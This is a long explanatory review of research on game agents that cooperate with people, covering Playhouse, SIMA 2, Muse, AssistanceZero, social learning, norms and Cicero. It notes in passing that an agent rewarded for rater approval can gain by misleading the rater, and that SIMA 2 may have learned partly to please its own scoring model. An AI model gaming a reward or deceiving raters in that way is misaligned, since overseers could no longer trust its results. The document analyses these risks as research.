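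For the next study, the researchers built the Playhouse, which has several rooms, and lengthened the sessions to five minutes. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021) describes an agent trained on these sessions by behaviour cloning. The agent received a small image and the setter's words, and learned to predict the solver's actions and typed words. It also learned to tell whether an image and an instruction came from the same session, which helped it connect words with what it saw.

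People then played as setters with the agent and judged over 70% of the interactions successful, about 75% of the human solvers' rate. (The paper's abstract gives 75% as the agent's own success rate.) These setters were not trying to make the agent fail. The agent needed less than 12 hours of new recordings to learn to handle a drum, an object it had never encountered, and about one hour to learn what "clear the table" meant.

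How well a cloned agent predicted recorded actions was a poor guide to how well it worked with people. Agents did better with live players when they were trained past the point where they best predicted unseen recordings. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) also found that training losses often correlated poorly with live judgements. So even a developer who trains only on recordings needs people to test the agents to find out which is best.

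### Marking progress and error

In the last stage, people played as setters with the cloned agent. In some sessions, a second person watched, took control when the agent was failing, and then handed it back, which produced recordings of corrections. Raters then browsed the sessions and marked moments of progress or error. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, they marked picking up the duck as progress and picking up anything else as an error.

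The Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the marks to train a reward model, a network that predicts people's judgements. Developers often train such models by asking people which of two attempts is better. But two Playhouse sessions might have different rooms, objects and instructions, so the researchers compared moments within one session. The model gives each moment t a value $U_t$, based on everything up to then, and the probability that a rater prefers a later moment t′ is

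$$\Pr(t'\text{ preferred to }t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_{t'}-U_t)}}$$

Training raises $U_{t'}$ relative to $U_t$ if all the marks between the two moments are for progress, and lowers it if they are all for errors. If $U_{t'}$ is 2 higher than $U_t$, there is an 88% chance that the rater prefers the later moment.

The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with the change in value as its reward:

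$$r_t=U_{t+1}-U_t$$

Without discounting, the rewards over a session add up to the final value of U minus its initial value. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the duck gains nothing if each drop lowers U as much as the pickup raised it.

During this training, the system recreated the house from a recorded session and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely, with no person present. A replayed setter can't respond to the agent, so if the agent asks "the white ball or the red one?", it gets no answer unless the recording contains one. The researchers also tried replacing the replay with a second agent that imitated setters. The resulting solvers did as well with live people as those trained on replays, but worse on a test built from difficult instructions.

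The agent trained on feedback succeeded in 89% of interactions with live setters, significantly more than with imitation alone. The paper gives this as both 92% and 93% of the human level. Feedback roughly doubled the success rate on a scripted test of placing one object next to another. On a set of difficult recorded scenarios, it also helped more than making the cloned agent over twice as large. An agent trained instead on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on people's instructions, which is good evidence that such rewards would have been a bad substitute for people's judgement here.

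The improvement was larger for movement than for speech. Raters' marks may also make an agent short-sighted. To put a book at the bottom of a stack, the agent has to take the other books off first, and a rater may mark that as an error.

| Data | Amount | Hours of recorded play |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom games, 2020 | 610,608 games, averaging 55 seconds | about 9,300 |
| Playhouse sessions between people, 2021 | 310,075 sessions of 5 minutes | about 25,800 |
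| Playhouse sessions with raters' marks, 2022 | 364,690 sessions of 5 minutes | about 30,400 |

The first two rows took twice as many hours of people's time, because each game had two players. Raters made about 5.1 million marks on the sessions in the last row, with an average of 1.2 raters per session. Watching them all at normal speed would have taken about 36,000 hours, though raters could skip through the recordings. Few game studios could pay for this much work, all of which was for one simulated house.

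### From one house to many games

DeepMind's next project, SIMA, spread the training effort over many games. The 2024 version followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in a range of 3D games. It used only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse, and it couldn't speak. Its successor, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model that already handles language and images.

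*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a new agent whose training data consists mostly of recordings of people playing. Some recordings came from pairs, with one person giving live instructions to the other, as in the Playhouse. Others came from people who played alone and described afterwards what they had done. Because recordings of play don't contain a player's thoughts, the larger Gemini Pro model added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check, for example by reading text on the screen. People had suggested most of these tasks while exploring the games.

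In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and came close to experienced players. Those players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and often ran out of time. When the SIMA Team measured people without the limits, the agent still came fairly close on average, though it was weaker at combat and gathering resources. It could also follow indirect instructions, such as going to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", and instructions in languages that its gameplay data didn't include.

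The researchers kept two games, Minecraft and ASKA, out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types tested, compared with two for its 2024 predecessor. Gemini had probably read a great deal about Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is the better test of an unfamiliar world. SIMA 2's success rate in ASKA was more than 10 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. On their first attempts, people new to the games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA. Their results are a weak basis for comparison because they learned the basics within two or three tasks.

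SIMA 2 could also improve in ASKA without further recordings. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each video from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it first passed fewer than a quarter and eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. But the same model had provided the scores used in training, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that model scored highly. Stronger evidence came from sessions in which people gave the improved agent instructions, where it built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2. The method still relied on human judgement, because the researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos.

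The SIMA Team calls SIMA 2 an interactive partner, but the team's main results measure whether the agent completed instructions. They don't show whether people got more done or enjoyed the game more when they played with it.

In the SIMA Team's tests, Gemini models without gameplay training completed only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of tasks. General-purpose models have since become much better at games. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that in October 2026 four Gemini 4 Argon agents defeated Minecraft's final boss after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They divided up the work themselves and warned one another of threats. But they played by writing programs, and CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* adds that they received structured data about the world, played on easy difficulty, and completed only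 one documented run. The result shows that a general model can plan a long game, but not that it can keep up with a person in real time.

*Game2Player* (2026) is closer to SIMA's setting. On its collection of downloadable games, the strongest closed models made about 60% of the possible progress. Two small open models roughly doubled their progress after training on gameplay and gained more than 20 points on a separate benchmark that uses different games. Gameplay training therefore still seems worthwhile for small models, which are more likely to run fast enough to play with a person.

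### Recordings of ordinary players

DeepMind paid people to play and describe what they were doing. Ordinary players produce far more recordings without pay, though a developer needs the right to use them. Microsoft trained Muse, released in 2025, on recordings of Bleeding Edge, an online game in which two teams of four fight. The training data contained more than a billion images with the matching controller actions, equivalent to over seven years of continuous play.

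Muse treats a match as one long sequence in which images $o_t$ and actions $a_t$ alternate, and learns to predict whatever comes next:

$$p(o_{1:T},a_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(o_t\mid o_{<t},a_{<t})\;p(a_t\mid o_{\le t},a_{<t})$$

The first factor predicts how the game will look after the player's latest action, so Muse can simulate the game. The second predicts the player's next action, which is behaviour cloning. A person can choose the actions while Muse generates the images, or Muse can generate both. Microsoft presented Muse as a tool for designers who want to see how an idea might play out. Its researchers tested whether the generated play was consistent and varied, and whether it kept objects that a designer had added. These tests don't measure how well Muse would play as a teammate.

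Most gameplay video online doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. *Pixels to Play* describes an earlier Minecraft project that trained a network on a smaller set of recordings with known actions, so that it could infer each action from the images before and after it. The researchers then used the network to label a large amount of online video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the later images show its result. *NitroGen* (2026) also reconstructed players' inputs, and trained an open model by behaviour cloning on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. But only 91 of the games have more than 100 hours each, and action role-playing games account for over a third of the total hours.

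Even a perfect record of images and button presses doesn't show why the player acted. Someone who walks to a tree in Minecraft may want wood, shade or a better view, and how an agent should help depends on which. For SIMA 2, some players described their actions afterwards, which supplied some of the missing reasons, but the SIMA Team notes that such descriptions are not causally tied to what the player intended at the time. Live instructions come before the action, so they are a better guide to its purpose.

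The recordings also don't show how people would respond to the new agent. In a recorded Bleeding Edge match, the teammates responded to the human player whose controls Muse learned to predict. If an agent in that player's place retreats where the person attacked, the recording can't show whether the teammates would have followed. More hours of play may include similar retreats, but only by human players, whom teammates may treat differently from an agent.

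### Working out what the person wants

An assistance game makes the missing intention part of the problem. It is a common-payoff game in which the person knows the goal and the agent doesn't. Write θ for the goal, $a_t$ for the agent's action and $b_t$ for the person's. The agent looks for a policy π that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,b_t;\theta)\right]$$

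where π can depend on everything the agent has observed, but not on θ. The agent also needs a model $\rho(b\mid s,\theta)$ of what a person with goal θ would do in situation s. If the person's actions depend only on these two things, the agent can infer the goal from its observations $h_t$ by

$$P(\theta\mid h_t)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{k<t}\rho(b_k\mid s_k,\theta)$$

Suppose an agent has built a wall four blocks high and assigns equal probability to the person having wanted three or four. The person breaks a block in the top row. If people do this 20% of the time when they want a lower wall and 1% of the time, by accident, when they don't, the probability that the person wanted three rises to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. The agent should now remove the rest of the row without waiting for further corrections.

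*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies assistance games to Minecraft and argues that they also avoid a weakness of learning from ratings. An agent rewarded for a rater's approval can gain by misleading the rater, whereas in an assistance game the agent's reward depends on the person's real goal. The agent also has a reason to ask questions or hold back when it is unsure. In training, though, the simulator can calculate that reward only because the developer gave it the goal. The advantage carries over to human players only if their goals and behaviour resemble the simulated ones.

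Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues had the agent help build houses in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The goals were houses people had built for an earlier study, and the agent was tested on houses it had not seen before. Each correct placement or removal of a block earned 1 point, and each incorrect one lost 1.

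This makes doing nothing very tempting. If the agent is right with probability p, changing a block earns on average

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

which is negative unless p is above one half. A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned early on that its blocks were usually wrong, and ended up building almost nothing. Even with extra rewards to encourage building, it contributed only 7% of the house.

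AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing the agent's actions. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. One network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which agent actions look promising, and how much reward will follow. During search, the agent simulates an action, samples a likely response from the person, and averages the reward over the possible goals. It acts after many simulations, and the network trains on the search's choices, the person's actual moves, and the true goal. The search mattered mainly during training, since switching it off afterwards made no difference to the results.

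To give the agent a simulated person to practise with, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded only 18 building sessions by five people, who worked alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. A model trained only to imitate these recordings worked too slowly, building 41% of a house in ten minutes alone, compared with 80% for people. When the researchers combined the model with planning, as Jacob and colleagues had done in chess and Diplomacy, it built 75%. Assistants trained with such partners also generally did best when paired with other simulated people.

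The main comparison was with an assistant that first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's actions, and then learned to imitate the experienced helper.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating from people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
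| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of the three assistants. They did not know what kind of assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

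This is good evidence that the method works with real people, but weaker evidence that it beats imitation in general. The imitation assistant had only nine sessions with the human helper to copy, while DeepMind's Playhouse agent learned from over 275,000. The task also suits an assistance game unusually well because each participant followed a fixed on-screen blueprint, so the goal never changed during play. Someone building a house for fun may decide halfway through to add a tower, and an agent already sure of the original plan may keep removing the tower.

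### Why developers rarely train with live players

None of these projects had people play continuously with an agent while it learned, partly because it would have taken too long. Each Capture the Flag agent played about 450,000 five-minute games. With one live player in every game, that would take 37,500 hours, or nearly 19 years of full-time work.

Early training would waste much of this time. Interactive Agents Group point out that if an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person will watch about a thousand before seeing anything to reward. At 55 seconds each, that is 15 hours. Until then, every verdict is the same and gives the agent nothing to learn from. The information in a yes-or-no verdict is at most

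$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where p is the chance of success. This comes to 0.011 bits for the beginner and 0.88 for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, so a verdict on the better agent can be worth nearly 80 times as much. DeepMind therefore began with imitation and asked people for feedback only once the agent was reasonably competent. Even then, reinforcement learning can be unstable, and a bad update might spoil the next hour of somebody's game.

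People also change as they play. Suppose an agent in the corridor keeps left for twenty meetings and then tries right to see whether that works better. By now, the person expects it on the left, so they collide. The agent learns that right is a bad choice, though it might have worked at the first meeting. Experience with a live partner goes out of date, partly because of what the agent did, whereas a frozen partner would respond the same way at any time.

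A workable compromise is to alternate between live play and training. The Interactive Agents Team tried this in the Playhouse with a single kind of request, to build a tower. People played 55,000 sessions with the cloned agent, raters marked them, and the researchers trained a new agent. People then played another 66,000 sessions with the new agent, and the researchers repeated the process. The agent improved each time, and after the second round it scored higher than people on a test of tower-building. At five minutes a session, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of live play.

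## What the agents learn about social behaviour

An agent that steps aside for a person in a corridor may have learned something about people, or it may step aside for anything that moves. Both kinds of agent earn the same score when only people approach, but a researcher could tell them apart by rolling a barrel towards them. Evidence of social skill is stronger when the test rules out more of these simpler explanations. By that standard, the evidence is strongest for copying. It is weaker on whether agents can infer what a partner knows or wants, follow a shared norm, or repay cooperation.

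### Copying a partner who knows the way

An agent that trains beside an expert doesn't automatically learn from it. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ndousse and colleagues put agents in a grid world where they earned points by visiting coloured squares in a hidden order and lost points for mistakes. Agents could find the order while losing the fewest points by watching an expert, but ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach them to do this. They learned to do it when the researchers also trained them to predict what they would see next. As with CECP in Overcooked, this made them anticipate the other player. The agents could then learn from experts in layouts they had not trained in.

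Ndousse's agents might still have been following others without learning the order. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) aimed to train an agent that remembers what it has copied. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier preprint in which the same DeepMind team described the work at length, points out that Ndousse's agents could not recall a route later in the same game.

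The DeepMind agent moves through a bumpy three-dimensional world, up to 37 metres across, with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each mistake. Every task has two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, so with n spheres a random order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in 60 for six. A scripted expert that knows the order walks the route for a while and then disappears. The network's weights are fixed during tests, so the agent can store what it learns about a new world only in its working memory.

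To measure retained knowledge, the researchers compare three scores: the agent's score alone, with the expert present for half the game, and with the expert present throughout. If E is the expert's own score, the measure is

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

Suppose the expert scores 20. Three imaginary agents would then come out as follows.

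| Agent | Alone | Expert for half the game | Expert throughout | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows, then forgets | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

An agent that remembers nothing can therefore score 0.75, so only scores above that are evidence of memory. An agent also doesn't score higher for becoming good at finding the order by trial and error.

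Of the two correct orders, which are equally difficult and earn the same reward, the agent consistently chose the one the expert demonstrated. The expert's presence alone would not explain this preference. An agent that merely explored more boldly near another player might play better, but it would have no reason to favour the expert's order. Psychologists use the same test to study imitation in animals.

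The researchers removed parts of the training method to find out what the agent needed. It needed a memory and an expert that was present in the world but sometimes left, since an agent whose expert never leaves gains nothing by remembering. It also had to practise estimating where the expert was, which kept its attention on the expert, and to train in worlds whose variety grew with its ability. These requirements are specific to this method and this world; Ndousse's agents, for example, learned to follow with a different prediction task.

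The preprint also includes a short proof that copying can't develop in some settings. The proof covers an agent that sees everything that affects its reward, stores a separate value for each situation, and earns rewards that don't depend on what the expert does. Such an agent can't learn anything from the expert's movements that it couldn't already learn from the situation, so training doesn't favour watching them. An agent learns to copy when its partner knows something it can't see. In most Overcooked kitchens both chefs see the whole game, which may be one reason so few Overcooked papers report anything like copying.

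All the experts in training were scripted. For the regular tests with human movement, a team member who knew the order played each task alone, and the system replayed the recording as the expert. The player took a few seconds to get oriented and never walked quite the same path twice, so an agent that had learned only the scripted experts' habits should have struggled. The agent could follow these recordings and repeat the route afterwards, which is good evidence that it can learn from human movement. But a recording can't wait for the agent to catch up, and the researchers had switched off its collisions so that the agent couldn't block it. The results don't show how well the agent would learn from someone who was trying to teach it.

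The scripted experts always knew the right order, so they never gave the agent a reason to doubt them. A player in a commercial game who realised this could lead the agent round in the wrong order for fun.

### Inferring what a partner knows or wants

An agent that copies its partner has to watch what the partner does, but one that gives advice also has to work out what the partner knows, so that it doesn't explain the obvious or leave out what matters. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in Minecraft, where 57 people each played three ten-minute search-and-rescue missions. Every mission had 24 low-risk victims, who each took 7.5 seconds to rescue and earned the player 10 points, and 10 high-risk victims, who each took 15 seconds and earned 30 points but died after five minutes. A third of the players learned about these values and about a device that beeped once outside a room with only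 low-risk victims and twice if anyone inside was at high risk. Another third learned only about the values, and the rest learned about neither.

Six American research institutions built artificial advisers. Three of these advisers attempted the same two tasks as a group of human observers. The first task was to infer which training a player had received, where a random guess would be right a third of the time. The second was to predict whether the player would rescue the victim in view.

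| | Player's training inferred correctly | Next rescue predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers (average of three) | 62% | 67% |
| Agent 3 | 75% | 70% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
| Agent 7 | 80% | 96% |

The comparison is biased towards the agents. Their own developers reported their accuracy, and the agents worked from surveys and exact logs of every event. The observers watched video in real time, could not replay it, and were marked wrong for every victim they missed. They also listened to what players said, which did not always match what the players did. When the experimenter paused a mission and asked which victims came next, a player might say "yellow", meaning high-risk, and then rescue the first green one. Some players explained afterwards that with so many blocked corridors they might never have found the green victim again. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents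 did better partly because they relied on behaviour.

A program can predict many rescues correctly without any idea of what the player wants. The high-risk victims are dead after five minutes, so it needs only the clock and the victim's colour. Inferring a player's training is a better test of social inference, because the answer concerns what the player knows. But an agent can still infer it by matching patterns, such as a pause at a door after a beep, without any general understanding of knowledge. The programme aimed to build advisers, but these agents gave the players no advice, so even their correct inferences didn't help the players.

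Agents built on language models communicate in words, which makes their apparent social reasoning easier to see but harder to verify. Shaji, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior*, had 27 people play 77 sessions with such agents in a small two-dimensional world. Each pair of human and agent had to colour four boxes to match four others, using flowers, moss and wood. One player had an axe and the other a pickaxe, so neither could be sure of finishing alone. Other language models then labelled five kinds of behaviour in the transcripts, including planning around the partner's actions, asking for clarification, and attributing unspoken beliefs or feelings to the partner.

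The agents showed all five kinds of behaviour, with people as well as with each other. Reflecting on their own actions was the most common, and attributing beliefs or feelings was the rarest. Shaji and colleagues call the behaviours emergent because nobody trained the models to produce them. But each agent had instructions to be "perceptive of the actions of your collaborator", to help that collaborator understand the task, and to write its plans on a private notepad, where much of the reflection appeared.

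A larger weakness of the marking is that it measures how often agents talk about their partners' minds, whereas Huang and colleagues measured how often agents were right. One of the examples given to the judging models is an agent telling its partner that they seem frustrated with a box, which counts as attributing a feeling whether or not the partner is frustrated. The judging models' agreement with the one human annotator ranged from fair to substantial, after the researchers had picked the set-up that agreed best for each behaviour.

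Results from games between two agents suggest that collaborative talk, such as asking for clarification, has little to do with success. Qwen3-Coder asked for clarification and planned around its partner most often, but finished the task in 50% of its sessions. MiniMax-M2 had much lower rates of every collaborative behaviour except reflection and tended to do everything itself, yet it finished in 96%. GLM-4.6, the model that played with people, finished in 98%. The people mostly enjoyed playing with it, though some wished it would work with them more and praise them less.

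AssistanceZero's response to people's corrections in Minecraft is better evidence that an agent has inferred what someone wants. But goal prediction was built into its network, so it didn't have to learn on its own that people have goals.

### Following a shared norm

A pedestrian and a driver approaching the same crossing usually know who should go first, even without a sign. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this situation to a game lasting about six seconds. One player controls the pedestrian's speed and the other the car's. Each starts with 50 points and loses points while speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains another 50. If they collide, the driver ends with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

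In groups of three, 96 people played 3,456 of these games with one another. A scripted player took the fourth place in each group, and nobody knew who they were facing. The researchers sorted the games by the pair's combined score and found three things that distinguished the high-scoring ones.

In good games, the outcome became clear early. Yang and colleagues trained a network to estimate the probabilities $p_i$ of three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision) from the last second of play, and measured the uncertainty as

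$$h=-\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy of a prediction over three possibilities is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and 0.57 bits when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. The players counted as deadlocked if the running total of entropy passed a threshold taken from the human games. In good games, one player also pressed on while the other gave way. An angle for each player measured this, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (yielding), and the two angles added up to about 90° when the roles fitted together. The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. When the start was even, the car did, since its driver had less to lose in a crash.

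The researchers wrote these three principles into a prompt for language models. Language models are too slow to play the game live, so the researchers trained a small network to imitate the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Other small networks imitated the same model under a plain prompt, a prompt to predict the opponent's next move, and a prompt to fear collisions more than it wanted to win. Then 24 new people each played 72 games against these networks, believing that most of their opponents were human. The pairs' average combined scores below are approximate, calculated from the ratios that Yang and colleagues report. A pair can earn at most 150.

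| Players | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Person and agent, plain prompt | 30 |
| Person and agent told to predict the opponent | 80 |
| Two people | 84 |
| Person and agent told to fear collisions | 107 |
| Person and agent given the three principles | 120 |

The comparison with two people, a gain of 43%, is the paper's headline. The more informative one is with the cautious agent, where the gain is 12%. A crash costs the pair 250 points, so avoiding crashes is worth a great deal in this game. If a pair averages 120 points in games without a crash and crashes with probability c, its expected score is

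$$(1-c)\cdot120-c\cdot250=120-370c$$

Cutting crashes from 10% to 2% would raise the two players' combined score from 83 to about 113, even without a norm. With this agent the combined score was about 120, so the three principles seem to have added something beyond caution. The people gained most, averaging 68 points against the agent compared with about 42 against each other. The agent averaged about 52, probably because it gave way more often than it went first.

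It is less clear that the agent had acquired a norm. Its prompt contained tactical advice, such as accelerating from a good starting position, and the language model also received running values for the uncertainty and the two angles, which were missing from the other prompts. No comparison prompt gave equally detailed advice without the principles. A clever player could also work out much of the advice from the scoring rules, since whoever loses less in a crash can take more risks.

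Yang and colleagues also argue that agents can't learn these principles by imitation or from the game's score alone. Networks that imitated the human games did worse than the norm-prompted one when the agents played each other. The network trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because it never saw anyone recover from a bad start. To test the claim about scores, the researchers trained one agent by reinforcement learning on the task alone and another with added terms for the principles. Neither agent played with people, and the second crashed about a third as often as the first. But the second also received a reward for the pair's joint welfare and twice the penalty for likely collisions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the principles from that of ordinary concern for the other player.

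The most useful result for game designers may be that copies of the same agent scored poorly in self-play unless their prompt told them who had the advantage. Without that information, identical players make identical choices, so both go or both stop. Two strangers in the corridor have no cue for which side to take, but at the crossing both can see who is closer, so they can share the convention "whoever is ahead goes first" without having met.

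### Repaying cooperation

Yang and colleagues hid players' identities so that nobody could reward or punish a partner for an earlier game. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues instead had people play the same small game with the same partner round after round.

Suppose two players each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the other 5. In a single round, defecting always pays better. Now suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that a partner stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. Cooperation is then worth at least as much as betrayal when

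$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\delta\ge\tfrac12$$

A player always gains by betraying a partner who cooperates unconditionally, and people do exploit such agents. But as long as both sides cooperate, the game records look the same whether or not a player would retaliate, so only records that include a betrayal can show the difference.

Crandall's program, S#, computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs before play begins. Some propose a joint plan and punish a partner who departs from it, others follow the partner's lead, and one cautious strategy guarantees a minimum payoff. S# keeps using a strategy as long as it meets a target for the program's own earnings. When the strategy falls short, S# lowers the target and may switch to another strategy. This lets it settle into cooperation within a few rounds, where most learning algorithms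 would need thousands.

Even so, when players could not communicate, the program did not reliably establish cooperation with people, and people did not reliably establish it with each other. The researchers then allowed cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that players chose from a fixed list before each round. Mutual cooperation roughly doubled, both between people and between people and the program. Although a selfish player could ignore the messages because they don't change the payoffs, they help players settle on the same plan in a repeated game, which has many stable ones, such as taking turns at the better outcome. Two copies of the program cooperated more than two people did, partly because the program kept to what it had proposed and many people did not.

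This is the best evidence in the section that a machine can sustain a social relationship with a person over time, but little of it concerns learned social behaviour. The designers wrote the program's messages and built in its punishments and honesty. The program learned which strategy to use with each partner. It also received a complete table of payoffs for a game with a few moves. But a player in a virtual world can betray a partner in ways that no table lists, such as by arriving late on purpose.

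### What a decisive test would vary

In nearly all these studies, a partner's aims and movements are correlated. A person who wants tomato soup walks to the tomatoes, so an agent that only responds to the movement behaves the same way as one that understands what the person wants. Evidence from inside the network is ambiguous too. Researchers could read the skill of CECP's partners from its internal numbers, and DeepMind found single units in its copying agent that tracked social information, but both might only summarise how the other player had been moving. To show that an agent uses such a summary, a researcher would have to alter the numbers directly and see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

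A decisive test would keep a partner's movements the same and change the partner's aim. Suppose a partner takes the same six steps towards a counter in two versions of a kitchen, having just seen an order for tomato soup in one and onion soup in the other. The agent sees the partner read the order both times, and the right way to help depends on the order. An agent that responds only to the steps must behave the same way in both versions. If it fetches a tomato with probability p, it is right with probability p in the tomato version and at most 1 − p in the onion version, so it can't average more than 50%. The reverse test keeps the aim and changes the movements, for example by blocking the usual path so that the partner has to set off in the wrong direction.

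The other abilities need their own variations. In tests of copying, the expert should sometimes be wrong, and the spheres should sometimes change places after it leaves, to show whether the agent remembers a path or an order of colours. In tests of norms, one group of players should get used to pedestrians going first and another to cars going first, with the same scoring for both. An agent that has only learned good tactics will treat the two groups alike. In tests of reciprocity, the partner should sometimes betray the agent by accident, for example through a slip that both can see, because people usually forgive such accidents.

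Researchers would also have to run each of these tests on agents trained in different ways. DeepMind's agent learned to remember because its experts kept leaving, and the proof about copying implies that a small change in what an agent can see may remove the skill altogether. If ten agents trained on ten different sets of tasks all pass, the training method probably produces the skill, but if only the agents whose training included orders and counters pass, what they learned is specific to kitchens.

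## Language-model teammates that talk with players

When a person and an agent meet in the corridor, the person can say "left". If the agent understands, they can pass without a shared habit and without either of them waiting to see which way the other goes. Speech also lets a player propose a plan for later ("I'll draw them off while you take the bridge") or ask for something the agent would never have guessed from movement. If the agent then heads for the wrong bridge, the player can correct it with a few more words. In Crandall and colleagues' repeated games, even a fixed list of messages roughly doubled cooperation between people and a program.

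Large language models make open conversation of this kind possible, but they are slow. A game that runs at 60 frames a second updates every 17 milliseconds, while a language model often needs hundreds of milliseconds to begin an answer and longer to finish it. A character that consulted the model before every step would have to stand still while it waited for each answer, even in a gunfight.

### A slow model and a fast controller

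The usual solution is to divide the work between the language model and a fast controller. The language model reads the conversation and a description of the game, and chooses an intention, such as taking cover behind a car. The controller carries out the intention and deals with anything urgent on the way. In commercial prototypes, the controller is often a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of conditions and actions that the game checks many times a second. For example, the tree might make a character shoot back if it is under fire and otherwise follow its latest instruction.

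Let μ be the language model, π the controller and d the delay between them. At time t,

$$z_t\sim\mu(z\mid h_{t-d}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(a\mid s_t,z_t)$$

where $h_{t-d}$ is everything the model had heard and observed when it began to work, $z_t$ is the intention it chose, and $a_t$ is the controller's action in the present state $s_t$. The controller sees the game as it is now, but the intention is based on the game as it was. Suppose that the circumstances behind an intention change at random, once every five seconds on average. The chance that an intention still makes sense when it arrives is then $e^{-d/5}$, or 55% after a delay of three seconds and 74% after 1.5 seconds.

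The latency budget below uses illustrative round numbers, not figures from any product. A player says "cover me from that window", and the model answers with a 20-token game command and a 60-token spoken reply. It produces these tokens, which are word fragments, one at a time at 100 a second.

| Stage | Each stage waits for the last to finish | Each piece moves on as soon as it is ready |
|---|---|---|
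| Detecting that the player has stopped talking | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Turning speech into text | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| Reading the prompt | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| Generating the command | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Generating the reply | 600 ms | 100 ms (first 10 tokens) |
| Producing the voice | 900 ms | 200 ms (first piece of audio) |
| **Character starts to move** | **1,550 ms** | **950 ms** |
| **Character starts to speak** | **2,450 ms** | **1,250 ms** |

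The method in the right-hand column, called streaming, halves the wait before the character speaks without making the model any faster. Its drawback is that the character may start running towards a window before the model has finished a reply that ends by asking "which window?". Even with streaming, the character starts to move 57 frames after the player's last word, so the controller has to keep it alive in the meantime.

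### Cicero

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, needed only the slow half of this design, because its games allowed five minutes of negotiation a turn, which is ample time for a language model. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate privately in pairs, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all submit their moves at once.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they tied Cicero's messages to its moves. A planner predicts what each player will do, using a KL penalty to keep the predictions close to human play, and picks a good move for Cicero. It also picks the move that would help Cicero most from the likely moves of the person Cicero is writing to. The researchers call this pair of moves an intent. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message to match. If the intent is for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with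 the other player's support, the message may ask for that support. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

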